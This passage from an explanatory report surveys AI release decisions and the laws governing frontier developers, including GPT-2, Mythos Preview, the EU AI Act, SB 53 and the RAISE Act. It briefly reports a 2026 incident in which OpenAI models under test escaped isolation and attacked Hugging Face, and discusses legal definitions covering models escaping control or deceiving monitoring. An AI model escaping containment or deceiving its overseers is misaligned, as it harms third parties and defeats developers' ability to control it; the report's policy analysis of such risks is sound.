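The companies were withholding knowledge as well as models, so the case is closer to disclosing a software flaw than to GPT-2. Defenders also have a remedy, because newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Replacing the old cryptography everywhere will be slow and expensive, but delaying publication gives people time to do it. Both companies had planned to finish the replacement in their own systems several years from now, and have moved that date up to the first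 half of 2027.

Outsiders have less to examine than they did with Mythos Preview, since the companies did not name the algorithms. But on December 2 the US government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and the companies say its announcement referred to the discoveries, so officials seem to have taken the findings seriously. It is also unclear how long the details can stay secret. Two rivals found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how far apart the two discoveries were.

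The US government's involvement was also new, as no official had told OpenAI what to say about GPT-2. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, the New York Times found that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appeared to be continuing it. Their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

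### Clark's second thoughts about GPT-2

In June 2024, Clark reconsidered the GPT-2 decision in his newsletter *Import AI*. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later, with far better models and with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI had not predicted the use he considered probably the most disruptive, which was mass-producing poor-quality content to make money. It had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, although few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread only when simple products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone to use.

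He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its warnings. One useful study tested whether readers believed synthetic news, but OpenAI had tested nothing comparable for its claim about impersonation. Two years later, Anthropic's detailed evidence on Mythos Preview met this criticism much better, whether or not Clark's essay influenced this.

Clark suspected that the slow release had led more people to build copies, such as Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The evidence partly supports him, because lack of access or the secrecy had motivated several of the people who built copies. But GPT-2 was cheap to reproduce, so some copies would probably have appeared anyway. If OpenAI had released the full model in February, malicious users would not have needed a copy.

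His last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He put the price of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, double the usual estimate to be cautious, and at $500 in 2024, also doubled. This argument is strong against any plan to keep a model scarce permanently, but weaker against staged release, which OpenAI intended to last for months. It does not apply to Project Glasswing if the partners repair their software before others get the same abilities.

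### The charge of publicity

Critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating danger to attract attention. Clark recalled that some people saw the GPT-2 release as "weird marketing for a trinket". In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) raises the question of "fear marketing" about Mythos. He is still unsure about GPT-2 but leans towards thinking that OpenAI was worried. In his view, OpenAI was cautious because it did not know what GPT-2 could do, while Anthropic was cautious because it knew very well what Mythos could do.

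Romero also argues that a company needs a good reason to give up revenue from its best model. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic gave up less than it might seem. It planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, and it released a model of the same class to the public after two months. Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. The warnings had, in effect, advertised the new model to potential customers as exceptionally capable.

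By September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios described them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI was a non-profit when it announced GPT-2, although its leaders were already looking for commercial funding. The financial incentive to make a model sound powerful was therefore greater in 2026, but there was also stronger evidence that the model was powerful. Whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, they were real and had been repaired.

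## How governments began to regulate AI developers after 2021

In 2023, governments began asking AI developers for promises. Over the next three years, the European Union, California and New York made some of those promises legal requirements, mainly for very large models. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it made that decision itself, but it already had legal duties that OpenAI did not have in 2019.

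### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

On July 21, 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to carry out significant new security testing, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations. They also agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 that month, so it evidently did not read this as a promise to keep weights private.

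Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments an "important bridge to government action". Nobody could enforce them until the government acted. Some called for outsiders to examine AI systems, but according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), they did not specify who would do this or who would hold the companies to account.

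An agreement at Bletchley, in England, that November had a similar weakness. Four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing.

Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated May 21, 2024, and had added more signatories by February 2025. Each company chose its own thresholds for severe risk and promised to publish them in a safety framework. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

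Some developers had already written such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. A framework generally names abilities that could lead to disaster, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it needs if a model has them. These frameworks improved on the OpenAI Charter, which had no such test. But each company still wrote its own rules, applied them to itself and could change them.

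### The executive order of October 2023

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023, went further by directing the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government. It based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, and applied it to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be altered to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models met this definition even if their developers had added safeguards.

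Until the department settled on technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the limit was 10²³. Companies had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

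The order therefore covered models that nobody outside the company had used, including some that the company had not yet trained. It did not require companies to get permission to train or release anything, or require researchers to submit papers.

The executive order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a second order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything the government had done under the rescinded one. The next president can revoke duties created by executive order, which is one reason the later state laws matter more.

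### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. They apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, including American companies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

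Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act set two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of any model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

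The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This could cover the mass deception that OpenAI feared in 2019. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. No American authority has a comparable general power over releases under the laws described here. The Act does not, however, require a provider to get approval before release.

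### Does the research exemption cover testing?

Article 2 of the Act has two exemptions for research. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions". A laboratory that trains a model, studies it and publishes only a paper is therefore largely outside the Act.

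An incident in July 2026 made the second exemption controversial. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the models reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing beyond the Act's reach. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

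No court has settled the matter, but the lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that has never been on the market. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission, since OpenAI had intended to isolate its test. But for a model already on sale, Article 55 requires the provider to address systemic risks that may come from the model's development as well as its use. The Commission could reasonably argue that this includes later tests of the same model. A new model that shares much of its training with one on sale would be harder to classify.

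### California's SB 53

In SB 53, California's legislature built on the companies' own frameworks. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The law has been in force since January 2026.

It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on large developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous abilities, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of models that only their own staff use.

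The state does not set the thresholds or approve the framework. A company can weaken its own rules if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. But a company that breaks a rule while it is in effect now violates the law. This gives companies some reason to follow their rules, though it may also encourage them to promise less.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and outsiders' role in that assessment. "Deploy" means making the model available to others for use, modification or copying, so it covers both downloadable weights and API access. The definition excludes giving someone access mainly to evaluate the model, so an arrangement like OpenAI's four GPT-2 research partnerships would probably not count as deployment.

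The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Almost everything OpenAI warned about with GPT-2, including misleading news, impersonation and spam, would fall outside this definition.

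SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This applies to a company that invents a danger for publicity as well as one that hides a danger, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details from its published documents, but it must keep the full version for five years and must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why. These descriptions come close to the public explanations that Brundage and colleagues requested in 2018.

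### Incidents and internal models

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public sees none of these reports, only an annual summary, starting in 2027, that names no companies.

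A model could escape from a test and hack another company without clearly causing a reportable incident. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model is reportable if it undermines the developer's monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. CBS News reports that the state alleged unfair competition and a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem and that the suit singled out OpenAI. The company had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered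 the public* (2026). If the state wins, developers could be liable for how they test unreleased models even where no AI law requires a report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revision brought the act close to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

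The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but developers do not have to submit a safety case that officials could reject. The Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York.

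The table compares the three laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
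| What they must assess | Systemic risks, for models above the higher threshold | Catastrophic risks, for large developers | As in California |
| What they must publish | Summary of training content | Transparency report; safety framework for large developers | As in California |
| What they must report to officials | Models that reach the higher threshold; serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risks; ownership and contact details |
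| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The American penalties are small for the companies they apply to. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to face it, and neither state law sets a fine for smaller frontier developers. Bad publicity or a lawsuit like California's may deter developers more than the fines.

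New York has begun to prepare for enforcement. It has opened a registration portal for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its attorney general announced a special AI unit on November 17 (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). Illinois will have a similar law from the start of 2027, which will also require independent audits.

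### The federal government in 2026

The federal government returned to voluntary cooperation. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

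This resembles the early access that OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for themselves, but it also involves the government. It could help where a company would otherwise choose its own examiners, although an intelligence agency is not the neutral board that Stanford researchers had proposed. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for developing, publishing or releasing models. A developer may therefore decline to take part and still publish.

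The state laws are under challenge. An order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws. However, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws over the past year was a statute. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors proposed in November to let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law in early December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*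 (2026).

### Export controls

Export controls come closest to regulating publication, because they can forbid a company from sending technology abroad. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. For the first time, the US government required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries.

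The rule exempted published weights, as published software had been exempt in 2019–2021. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a private model to many countries, but not to post it for everyone. This left an obvious gap if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities from foreign adversaries. The exemption made more sense as a way to avoid a conflict with free speech and open research, and the strongest models were already closed. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

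The following year, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were hosted models, so export controls can affect even models that stay on their owner's computers.

China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft listed 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. It would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If developers needed even a simple licence to post restricted weights, China would control open release more directly than the United States does. This would matter a good deal because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. The draft was not yet final in early December.

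### What the rules reach

The next table shows which kinds of release each rule covers. "Yes" means that some legal duty applies to a model above the relevant threshold, though the developer seldom needs permission.

| Rule | Research paper | Open weights | Hosted model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, including planned training |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, with fewer duties below 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Partly; the research exemption is in dispute |
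| SB 53 and RAISE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for large developers |
| US order of June 2026 | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, before release |
| US weights rule of 2025 (withdrawn) | No | No | Only if the weights went abroad | Only if the weights went abroad |
| China's draft of 2026 | Exempt once public | Exempt once public; simplified licensing for new releases | Not for use through a website, app or API | Only if deployed abroad |

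The European and American laws apply to models and their developers, not to published ideas, so they do not cover a paper that explains how to build a dangerous model. They also do not require companies to publish their methods.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 under the current thresholds

Shevlane cites training estimates of about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for the largest GPT-2 and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which make it possible to check whether the new laws would have covered these models.

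| Threshold | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³: normal minimum for a general-purpose model in the EU | 40 times too small | About 3 times over |
| 10²⁵: presumed systemic risk in the EU | 4,000 times too small | About 32 times too small |
| 10²⁶: SB 53, RAISE and the 2023 order's general limit | 40,000 times too small | About 320 times too small |

None of the three laws would normally apply to GPT-2. OpenAI and the students who copied the model would all be free to release it at once, in stages or never. GPT-3 would also fall outside both state laws. Its training compute exceeded the 2023 order's lower limit of 10²³ operations, but that limit applied only to models trained mainly on biological data.

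However, if OpenAI offered GPT-3 in Europe through an API, it would have to document the model, inform the businesses that built products with it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. "Jan", the researcher who wanted to know whether GPT-3's training data contained the answers to its tests, could learn something from the summary, but probably not enough to check individual questions.

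This comparison makes current law look weaker than it is. GPT-3 was among the most advanced models of 2020, and lawmakers set the thresholds for the much larger models that came later. The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. A fuller comparison would also cover what would happen if a large company made the same decisions today about a model above every threshold.

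Staged release would still be voluntary. The company would have to publish a transparency report with each version it deployed, and it would have to assess systemic risks if it offered the model in Europe. The European assessment might cover OpenAI's worry about fake news, but the Californian one would hardly address it. While the company held back the largest version, California could require summaries of the risks from its internal use. The company would not have to share the model with outside researchers, but it would have to disclose how much outside evaluators had been involved.

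A company offering a hosted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, would have the same duties. It could still decide which customers to admit, subject to other laws, and which academics got free access. If it kept a model entirely to itself, as DeepMind did with Gopher, California would not require it to publish a deployment report, but it would still need a framework that covered internal use.

The new laws changed the rules for research papers least. A company could still publish its training method in full, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-3, or keep it secret, as it did with GPT-4. Conferences could still require impact statements or drop them. Google could still tell its employees to withdraw a paper like "Stochastic Parrots", subject to ordinary employment law. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if they are responsible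 for addressing critical safety risks. That protection would not help a researcher whose employer blocked a paper on bias or energy use.
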